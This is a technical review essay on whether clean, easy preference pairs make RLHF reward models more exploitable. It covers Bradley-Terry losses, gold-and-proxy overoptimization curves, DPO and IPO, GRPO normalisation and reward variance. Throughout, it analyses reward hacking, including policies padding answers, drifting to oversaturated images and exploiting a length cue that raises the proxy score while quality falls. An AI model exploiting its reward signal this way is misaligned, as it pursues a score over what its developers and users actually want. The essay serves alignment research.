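# Whether Cleaner and Easier Preference Pairs Make Reward Models More Exploitable

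## Preference pairs, reward models and how exploitation is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It spread because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers first use these judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The reward model only approximates people's judgements, and it makes mistakes. If it gives some bad responses high scores, training pushes the language model towards them, and quality falls while the score keeps rising.

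By better preference data, people usually mean comparisons with correct labels and a plain difference between the two responses. There are equally reasonable arguments that such data makes reward models more exploitable and that it makes them less so. Both depend on how a reward model learns to score responses from comparisons and how those scores are used to train a policy.

### From pairs to a policy

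The procedure has three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied to summaries of Reddit posts. First, annotators compare responses. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source.

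The next step fits the reward model. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the reward difference. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ for the other, and $r$ for the score. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

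Δ is the predicted gap between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. It keeps falling as Δ grows but never reaches zero. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as Liu and colleagues point out. They also work through the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting the model is then logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so a feature with the same value in both does not affect the loss for that pair.

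The last step optimises the language model, now called the policy, against the scores. Reinforcement learning does this by adjusting the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$; the KL coefficient β sets its weight. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model trained. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. The best policy therefore depends on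 the size of the predicted reward gap between two responses, as well as its sign.

Best-of-N is a cruder optimiser. It samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking counts. The usual formula for its divergence from the starting policy is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 0.6 at N = 4, 3.2 at N = 64 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Much of the literature treats this as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outcomes, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. It is nearly exact when every individual response is so improbable that N samples hardly ever repeat, a condition that long answers usually meet and one-word answers do not.

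### Clean labels and easy pairs

A label is clean if it matches the true order of the two responses and noisy if it reverses that order. The flip rate ε is the share of labels that are noisy. The quality gap is the difference in true reward between the two responses, and a pair is easy if the gap is large and hard if it is small. Easy and hard pairs both occur with clean and noisy labels, and the table shows an example of each of the four combinations, built from the PRISM prompt.

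| | Easy pair: large quality gap | Hard pair: small quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean label** | One response names the right president, the other the wrong one. The label favours the right name. | Both name the right president, and one adds a pointless sentence. The label favours the tidier response. |
| **Noisy label** | The same right and wrong names. The annotator misclicks, and the label favours the wrong one. | The same two correct responses. The label favours the one with the pointless sentence. |

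In ordinary data, cleaner preference pairs also tend to be easier, because labels are more reliable when the quality gap is larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 produces the correct label 62% of the time, and a gap of 3 produces it 95% of the time. Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree therefore removes mostly hard pairs, and discarding hard pairs also removes most of the flipped labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement in real annotation is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, and reports that estimated noise rates in public datasets range from slight to nearly 50%.

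Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 300,000 pairs of responses from a single 4-billion-parameter model and labelled them twice, once by always choosing the response with the higher true reward and once by sampling from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of pairs. The rate would be the same if every pair had a quality gap of about 0.7, so pairs from one policy are, on the whole, hard.

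A study that filters real preference data and finds a change has therefore probably altered both how clean and how easy the pairs are. Separating the two means giving hard pairs correct labels, or flipping labels regardless of the reward gap. Both require knowing the true reward, which nobody knows when the judges are human.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem by using a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model trains on those labels. The experimenters then optimise a policy against the proxy, score the resulting responses with both models, and plot the two scores against KL divergence. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. There were 100,000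 comparisons, a tenth of them held out. The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Aouad and colleagues used the same design at a more current scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and evaluated on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

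As optimisation continues, proxy reward keeps rising, while gold reward rises at first, peaks and then declines. The pattern is regular enough that Gao and colleagues could fit simple curves to it. Optimisation beyond the peak is called overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with human judges. They trained policies with stronger and weaker KL penalties and asked people to rate the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

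In the 2022 design, the gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the flip rate was zero. Overoptimization still appeared, so it does not require label noise. This doesn't show that clean labels cause overoptimization, because the published comparison has no condition with noisy labels. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels but dropped the idea after seeing noisier results. The pairs also weren't selected to be easy; they came from one policy, with whatever quality gaps happened to arise.

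The design also misses any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, as its inventors acknowledge. It measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels.

### Three measures of exploitability

Exploitability is how early and how far gold reward falls behind proxy reward as optimisation proceeds. Three numbers can be read off the curves:

- the divergence at which gold reward peaks, where an earlier peak means a more exploitable model;
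- the fall after the peak, from the highest gold reward to the gold reward at some fixed larger divergence;
- the difference between proxy and gold reward at equal optimisation, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy.

"Equal optimisation" has a clear meaning only within a single optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result, and they advised against using KL divergence to compare the two.

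The measures can also disagree. When the same experimenters added a KL penalty, the third measure got worse because proxy reward at a given divergence rose, while gold reward, which represents the policy's real quality, did not measurably change. Apparent gain also depends on the proxy's units. Doubling every score a proxy gives doubles its apparent gain, yet best-of-N picks exactly the same responses. Experimenters therefore put the scores on a common scale first. Gao and colleagues centred and recalibrated their proxies, and Aouad and colleagues divided each proxy's scores by their own standard deviation. This step is especially important when comparing clean with noisy training data, because clean labels may enlarge the scores. The first two measures don't depend on units under best-of-N, but they can't be determined if the run stops before the peak.

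Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use a single summary, the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. This is in effect the third measure, accumulated over the whole run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues against relying on average rewards, because they hide disagreements in the high-reward tail, where those disagreements affect the policy most. It instead compares the full distributions of scores.

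### Why low accuracy is something else

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. Less accurate models are not always more exploitable, but accuracy is easy to measure, and many authors use it as a proxy for resistance to exploitation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), on image generation, sorts reward models into strong and weak by their accuracy and offers the reasonable hypothesis that the weak ones are more prone to reward hacking, another name for this kind of exploitation.

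Take an invented prompt to which a policy gives four kinds of response, and two reward models that score them.

| Kind of response | Share of samples | Gold reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 33% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Good | 33% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Poor | 33% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Padded nonsense | 1% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Draw pairs of different kinds at random from the policy. Model A ranks 97% of them correctly, since its one mistake concerns a kind of response that almost never turns up. Model B confuses good with poor and manages 68%. Best-of-N then gives these average gold rewards:

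| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising against A | 1.98 | 2.68 | 2.55 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Optimising against B | 1.98 | 2.61 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At N = 4, the more accurate model gives slightly better results. Its gold reward peaks at N = 7, and by N = 256 almost all of the policy's output is padded nonsense. Model B's mistakes are in the middle of the ranking, and heavy optimisation moves the policy past that range. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the least acceptable of three responses has a 2% probability and earns the highest proxy reward.

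In a second case, the proxy is inaccurate but gold reward never falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, where the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The proxy then ranks only 75% of pairs correctly. By a formula that Gao and colleagues derive, gold reward still rises half as much as proxy reward, so it lags behind but never turns down. This produces a large gap on the third measure and nothing on the second.

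Actual reward models fall between these extremes. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They compared each model's accuracy with how much a policy optimised against it improved in gold reward, as a fraction of the improvement from optimising gold directly. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, so accuracy is informative. But models of similar accuracy behaved very differently, some with almost no decline in gold reward and others with a marked one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark and improvement in the trained policy.

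Low gold reward after training is weak evidence of exploitation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The policy then ends up with low gold reward because it has barely changed. Distinguishing it from a policy whose gold reward peaked and then fell requires the curves of gold against proxy reward.

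### The two hypotheses

The case against clean and easy data is that clean labels make the reward model overconfident and easy pairs let it rely on crude cues. If the better response wins every time, no disagreement limits the scores, and the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, however small the real difference in quality. In the PRISM example, the correct answer is also much longer, so a model that simply counted words would get the pair right. Once such a cue has brought the loss close to zero, little pressure remains to learn anything finer. Test pairs of the same sort don't reveal the problem, because the cue gives high accuracy on them too. Optimisation then produces responses with more and more of the cue, the overconfident model scores them very highly, and gold reward peaks early and falls far.

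Some indirect evidence supports the part about cues. Kim and colleagues examined a mathematics benchmark that pairs correct human solutions with wrong ones from an unaligned model. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so length often indicated which solution was correct. Accuracy on these pairs explained at most 3% of the variation in overoptimization between reward models. When the researchers had a machine rewrite the human solutions step by step and took the wrong ones from a variety of models, accuracy explained between 60% and 82%. These were test pairs, however, so the results don't directly show that training on pairs with such cues does damage.

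The opposite hypothesis holds that noise and hard pairs corrupt the signal that optimisation amplifies. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* states that reward models memorise wrong labels and that policies exploit the resulting blind spots. Each wrong label raises the score of a response that deserves a lower one, and optimising for the highest score selects for these errors. Hard pairs add to the damage because they carry most of the wrong labels and contribute little information about quality. On this view, training on clean and easy data should make true quality peak later in optimisation and decline less afterwards.

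The two hypotheses rest on different failures, both described by Gao and colleagues. In the first, the proxy is noisy, so part of the optimisation selects for noise. In the second, a cue such as length is reliable in the training data but useless outside it, and it misleads the policy once responses move outside that range. Gao and colleagues expected the second failure to account for most of the decline in gold reward they observed, which favours the case against easy pairs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also emphasise surface features that consistently won approval during training, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

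The two hypotheses hardly conflict over hard pairs with clean labels. Such pairs are useful under the first hypothesis because crude cues fail on them, and the second counts hard pairs as harmful mainly because of the wrong labels that come with them. The hypotheses conflict more over flipped labels on easy pairs, which usefully limit the model's confidence under the first but only do harm under the second.

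## How clean labels enlarge reward differences, and what that does to the policy

The argument against clean data starts from the claim that consistent labels make a reward model overconfident. The training loss alone explains how this happens, but whether it harms the policy depends on how the optimiser uses the reward scores.

### Why the predicted gap keeps growing

Training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ by pushing the two scores apart. The strength of the push is the size of the derivative,

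$$\sigma(-\Delta) = 1-\sigma(\Delta),$$

which is the probability the model still gives to the other response being better. It shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

Take one pair with a clean label, and suppose that each training step simply adds $\sigma(-\Delta)$ to its predicted gap. Starting from equal scores, the gap develops like this:

| Steps taken | Predicted gap | Implied probability that the label is right | Size of the next step |
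|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 76% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

From about the tenth step on, ten times as much training adds roughly 2.3 to the reward gap. The gap grows slowly but without limit, and it grows the same way whether the two responses differ slightly or enormously in quality.

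Disagreement changes this. Suppose the data contain many pairs that the model cannot tell apart, and a share $p$ of the labels favours one side. The average push is then $p - \sigma(\Delta)$, which reaches zero at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 10% of labels reversed, the predicted reward gap stops growing at 2.2, and with 1% reversed it stops at 4.6. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, a true gap of 0.5 produces 62% agreement, and the predicted gap settles at the correct value of 0.5. The reward model therefore learns the size of the quality gap from how often annotators disagree. Labels that always favour the better response remove that information.

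This depends on the model being unable to tell the pairs apart. Most datasets label each pair once, and a large network can often memorise a reversed label, so the gap on that pair grows without limit in the wrong direction. Gaps grow without limit exactly when some set of scores fits every label at once. In a model that adds up weighted features, doubling the weights then doubles every gap and lowers the loss further. Clean labels make this condition much easier to meet because the model doesn't need to memorise reversed labels. In practice, growth ends when training stops or when a penalty on large weights or scores balances it. Iterative data smoothing can also stop it by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own softer estimates.

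Clean easy pairs raise reward scores faster at first, but clean hard pairs can eventually inflate them more. Consider a toy reward model with a single feature, the true quality of the response, so that the right weight is exactly 1. One copy is trained on clean pairs that differ by 2 and another on clean pairs that differ by 0.2, both with a step size of 0.1. After 100 steps, the weight is 1.8 with the easy pairs and 0.95 with the hard pairs. After 1,000 steps, the weights are 3.0 and 6.5. The loss on the easy pairs soon gets close to zero, so their weight grows slowly. The hard pairs need a much larger weight before their loss is that small (15, for a predicted gap of 3), so training keeps increasing it. The argument from overconfidence is therefore an argument against perfectly consistent labels, and is not in itself a reason to avoid large quality gaps.

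### When no reward model stands in between

The consequences are most extreme in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same logistic loss, but the predicted gap is now

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right].$$

The bracket measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. The coefficient β is supposed to keep that shift small, as it does in reinforcement learning.

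Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic and fails when one response always wins. Minimizing the loss then requires an infinite reward gap, so the best policy gives the losing response zero probability at any β. The coefficient only sets how much a given gap shifts the odds. A gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds by 100 at β = 1 and by about $10^{20}$ at β = 0.1, but an infinite gap produces an infinite shift at both.

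Small samples make this worse. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three independent annotators will all prefer it 51% of the time, making the data look deterministic. With one label per pair, every pair looks deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to the logarithmic scale. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% earns as much extra reward as raising it from 50% to 91%, although the second change is surely worth more to users.

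They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does because the reward model underfits. Its ideal scores on such data would be infinite, but regularisation keeps them finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. By this account, a reward model trained longer on cleaner labels would also lose some of the protection, though they did not test that. Their experiments used small artificial decision problems.

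Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives this loss as the squared distance between the bracket above and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds by about 150 and then stops, because going further raises the loss. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the squared loss keeps the ratios between responses' probabilities close to those of the starting policy.

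*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair without keeping either probability near its starting value. If both probabilities fall a hundredfold, their ratio is unchanged, but the lost probability goes to responses that no annotator compared. The objection seems mathematically right to me, and it means that a finite target on each pair is not equivalent to a working KL penalty.

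Bringing back an explicit reward model also helps in some settings. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the finite gaps of a reward model instead of fitting the labels directly. The method did about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

### Where the growth happens inside the network

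Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced the growing gaps to the reward model's hidden states. The network turns a prompt and response into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and multiplies it by a final weight vector to get the score. The score is therefore the length of the weight vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector kept a length of about 1 throughout training, but the distance between the hidden states of a pair's two responses kept growing, unevenly, with a tail of very large values. They conclude that this dispersion is the main source of overoptimization.

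They use "overoptimization" to mean that a reward model's accuracy rises on familiar kinds of pairs but stalls or drops on unfamiliar ones, rather than that gold reward falls. Their first experiments therefore measure accuracy, not exploitability. They used a gold model, ArmoRM, to label 51,200 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset covering 17 language models. They then trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on these labels with several losses, and tested them on four new language models' responses to new prompts. The table gives the rank correlation with the gold model (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings) for two of the smaller reward models.

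| Training loss | Llama-3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic loss | 0.507 | 0.557 |
| Standard loss with their regulariser | 0.521 | 0.557 |
| Hinge loss, which stops pushing at a fixed gap | 0.513 | 0.556 |
| Standard loss with an extra push on each score | 0.494 | 0.520 |
| Gap divided by the size of the two scores | 0.449 | 0.451 |

Pushing the scores apart harder made the ranking worse, as Hong and colleagues' explanation predicts. But the hinge loss, which directly stops the gap from growing, barely beat the standard loss on one model and did no better on the other. Removing the size of the scores gave the worst results. If unbounded gaps were the main problem, both changes should have helped more. Hong and colleagues do report that their regulariser's advantage grows with model size.

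The regulariser is also an odd tool for the job. It adds to the loss a small multiple λ of

$$\left(\text{average of all scores in the batch}\right)^2.$$

They describe the regulariser as a penalty on extreme scores, but a pair scored +10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The formula penalises batches whose scores are high or low overall and does not limit the gap within each pair. Hidden states were still much less dispersed with the regulariser than without it, so it is useful, though probably not because it caps the predicted gap.

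Hong and colleagues then optimised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with the regulariser and one without. Gold reward levelled off in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. It did not fall in either run, so neither showed overoptimization as the gold-and-proxy experiments define it. Both runs used β = 0.05, so if the two reward models' scores differed in spread, the KL penalty also held the policy back more strongly in one run than in the other.

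In a larger test, they trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's set of 80,000 preference pairs. As λ rose from zero to 0.01, accuracy on the hard pairs of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, accuracy on its easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. A policy trained with a moderately regularised reward model (λ = 0.001) won 9.02% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that corrects for length, while one trained with the standard reward model won 8.41%. Its responses averaged 1,337 in length instead of 2,180. The drop in length suggests that the regulariser changed which responses the reward model prefers, not just how confidently it prefers them. None of these experiments compares clean with noisy labels, so they don't show that clean labels produce the dispersion.

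### Inflated scores under a KL penalty

Suppose that clean labels do nothing except multiply every score by some factor $c$. The objective of reinforcement learning becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

The factor in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ is the same as dividing β by $c$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses this equivalence to separate real effects of a change to the reward from changes of scale. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the best policy at β = 1 produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. Tripling the scores raises that ratio to 20.

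A developer who switches to cleaner labels and leaves β unchanged therefore weakens the penalty unintentionally. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that training with a well-tuned KL penalty was stable and moved away from the starting policy only slowly, but was sensitive to the coefficient and could overoptimise when the penalty was relaxed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains why such damage can appear suddenly. The optimal policy weights responses exponentially by their reward, so under strong optimisation a few rare responses with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, and can even reverse the direction in which weaker optimisation moved the policy.

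Because of this equivalence, the best policy for the inflated scores at any β is one that the original scores would have produced at a smaller β. Both sets of scores therefore give the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, with the peak at the same divergence. At a given β, inflation only moves the policy further along that curve. It doesn't make the reward model more exploitable by the first two measures, the position of the peak and the fall after it.

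Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so neither inflation nor any other distortion that keeps the order intact affects it.

### Dividing by the spread

Many training methods rescale rewards during training, commonly by subtracting each batch's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average doesn't change the best policy, but *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that, on the original reward scale, the division multiplies the KL coefficient β by the standard deviation. If clean labels triple all the scores, the standard deviation and the effective KL coefficient also triple, which cancels the inflation.

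Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes dividing by the group's standard deviation as rescaling the effective temperature, which plays the role of β. GRPO does this separately for each group, so differences in spread between prompts disappear. Four responses with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four responses with scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. The policy then learns as much from differences of a hundredth of a point, which may be pure error, as from differences of a whole point.

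Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking in image generation to this magnification. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images per prompt, using one of two reward models. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within each group, so the division magnified them more, which is consistent with the earlier collapse. But with only two reward models, many other differences between them could explain why the images deteriorated sooner with HPSv2.

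In a better-controlled test, they kept UnifiedReward but rewarded each image for its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it outscored, instead of for the score itself. This substantially reduced the dark drift and raised the result on their benchmark of how well images match prompts from 63.6 to 64.3. Replacing UnifiedReward with a model that compares two images directly raised the benchmark result to 69.5. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the new reward model, though changing the objective was enough to reduce the visible hacking.

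That result doesn't quite support their explanation that win rates spread the rewards out and so avoid magnifying small gaps. A win rate turns even a tiny difference into a full win, and GRPO then normalises the win rates as well, so the four scores a hundredth of a point apart still get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34. Win rates do remove the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, one image with an exceptional score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while the top image by win rate gets 1.53. The method probably helped by limiting the reward for exceptional scores, which are the ones most likely to come from a flaw in the reward model.

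They also reversed 10% of the pairwise outcomes at random during training, and the benchmark result fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. These errors were in the reward that the policy received, so the experiment does not test errors in the labels used to train a reward model.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Small gaps cause the opposite problem in methods that don't divide by the spread. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the current policy to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses. When it is low, the gradient is small, and they prove that it stays small long enough to delay learning. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

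$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold reduction in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to gold reward as well as to proxy reward.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, all put on a common scale. Five were trained on clean labels from ArmoRM and differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth was the gold reward, compressed so that every ranking stayed the same but the scores were closer together. This compressed model was perfectly accurate and had a reward variance of 0.11. The model trained only on the policy's own pairs ranked 66% of such pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the compressed model raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on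 one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial compressed model, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy need not correlate negatively with the gain in other collections of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

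The five trained models also bear on the choice between easy and hard pairs. Pairs from a single policy tend to be hard, while UltraFeedback's pairs come from many models and probably have wider quality gaps. As the share of the policy's own pairs rose from zero to 100%, reward variance increased from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy on the policy's responses from 59% to 66%. Clean hard pairs seem to have taught the reward model to separate the responses that the policy produces. The benefit may equally have come from training on the kind of text the policy writes, since the experiment changed the difficulty of the pairs and the source of their text together.

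High variance could also speed up overoptimization, because a steep objective quickly moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, whether or not it is good. The experiments provide some evidence for this but don't settle it. When training against a proxy ran long enough, gold reward levelled off sooner than when training used the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell. In a second set of experiments with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise correspondingly. Training with more accurate models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

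These reward models differed in both variance and ranking. A test that isolates variance would take one imperfect reward model, change only the spread of its scores, and train until gold reward had passed its peak. If the change only multiplied the scores by a constant, we could already predict the result for the best policy, because it is equivalent to dividing β by that constant. Larger scores would make gold reward peak earlier in training, but at the same KL divergence and the same height.

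### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

A short calculation separates the harm that inflation can do from the harm it cannot. As β falls, the best policy moves towards higher-scoring responses, and its average gold reward $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

where the covariance is taken over the responses the policy currently produces to a prompt. Gold reward keeps rising as long as better responses tend to have higher scores, and it peaks when that stops being true. If the reward model ranks every response correctly, the covariance can never be negative. Inflating its scores may then make the policy less varied, but it cannot lower gold reward.

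The two invented reward models from the previous section show the difference. Model A gives its top score to rare padded nonsense, while model B's only mistake is to confuse good responses with poor ones. The table gives the gold reward of the best policy at β = 1 when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor.

| Scores multiplied by | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, optimising against A | 2.44 | 2.39 | 1.87 | 0.55 |
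| Share of padded nonsense with A | 5% | 16% | 37% | 82% |
| Gold reward, optimising against B | 2.42 | 2.75 | 2.90 | 2.99 |

The same inflation ruins the policy trained on A but improves the one trained on B. For A, the inflation is an error of scale, and a developer can undo it exactly by multiplying β by the same factor, which restores the results in the first column. But A also makes an error of ranking, because it scores nonsense highest. A stronger penalty only keeps the policy from reaching that nonsense, so no value of β brings the gold reward of a policy trained on A above about 2.5, whereas with B it approaches 3.

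In practice, clean labels are unlikely to enlarge all reward gaps equally. If they multiply the gaps by five on factual questions and leave them unchanged on creative writing, no single β suits both, and a developer has to rescale the scores for each prompt or accept a compromise. GRPO does that rescaling automatically, but it also magnifies meaningless gaps. Uneven inflation still can't make gold reward fall on a prompt whose responses the reward model ranks correctly.

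Overconfidence alone therefore does not make the case against clean labels. It can push a policy past the peak sooner at a fixed β, but a peak exists only if some of the highest-scoring responses are bad. Average accuracy hardly measures tail calibration, which determines whether the highest scores can be trusted. An experimenter can tell errors of scale from errors of ranking by training one reward model on clean labels and another on noisy ones, then optimising against each with both best-of-N and a fixed β. If the clean-label model does worse only at the fixed β, scale is the likely cause. If it also does worse under best-of-N, the labels have changed the ranking.

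## Which features easy pairs, hard pairs and ties teach

A reward model trained on clean labels can still give its highest scores to bad responses. It can fit every label while relying partly on a cue such as length, which a policy can then exploit.

### Why error-free pairs reward a cue

Take a reward model with two features:

$$r = a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}.$$

All its training pairs are clean and easy, with one response always 2 units better than the other. The better response is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in the other 10%, so the data contain counterexamples to the rule that longer is better. A model that put weight only on quality would rank every pair correctly.

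The length weight still grows, because a wider predicted gap always lowers the loss and a positive length weight widens the gap in nine pairs out of ten. If training starts from zero and moves in small steps, *b* is 0.37 when *a* reaches 1, 0.64 when *a* reaches 2 and 0.81 when *a* reaches 3. The value of *b* levels off at 1.10. The model ranks every pair correctly throughout, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't reduce the length weight, because it depends on the proportion of each kind of pair, not the total number.

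Suppose a policy can pad its answers, and each unit of padding lowers quality by 0.2 units. At *a* = 3, a unit of padding subtracts 0.6 from the proxy reward for lost quality and adds 0.81 for length, so the proxy reward rises by 0.21 while true quality falls. Longer training would eventually fix this, because the quality weight keeps growing and the length weight doesn't. But padding keeps raising the proxy reward until *a* is about 5, which takes roughly fifty times as much training as reaching 3.

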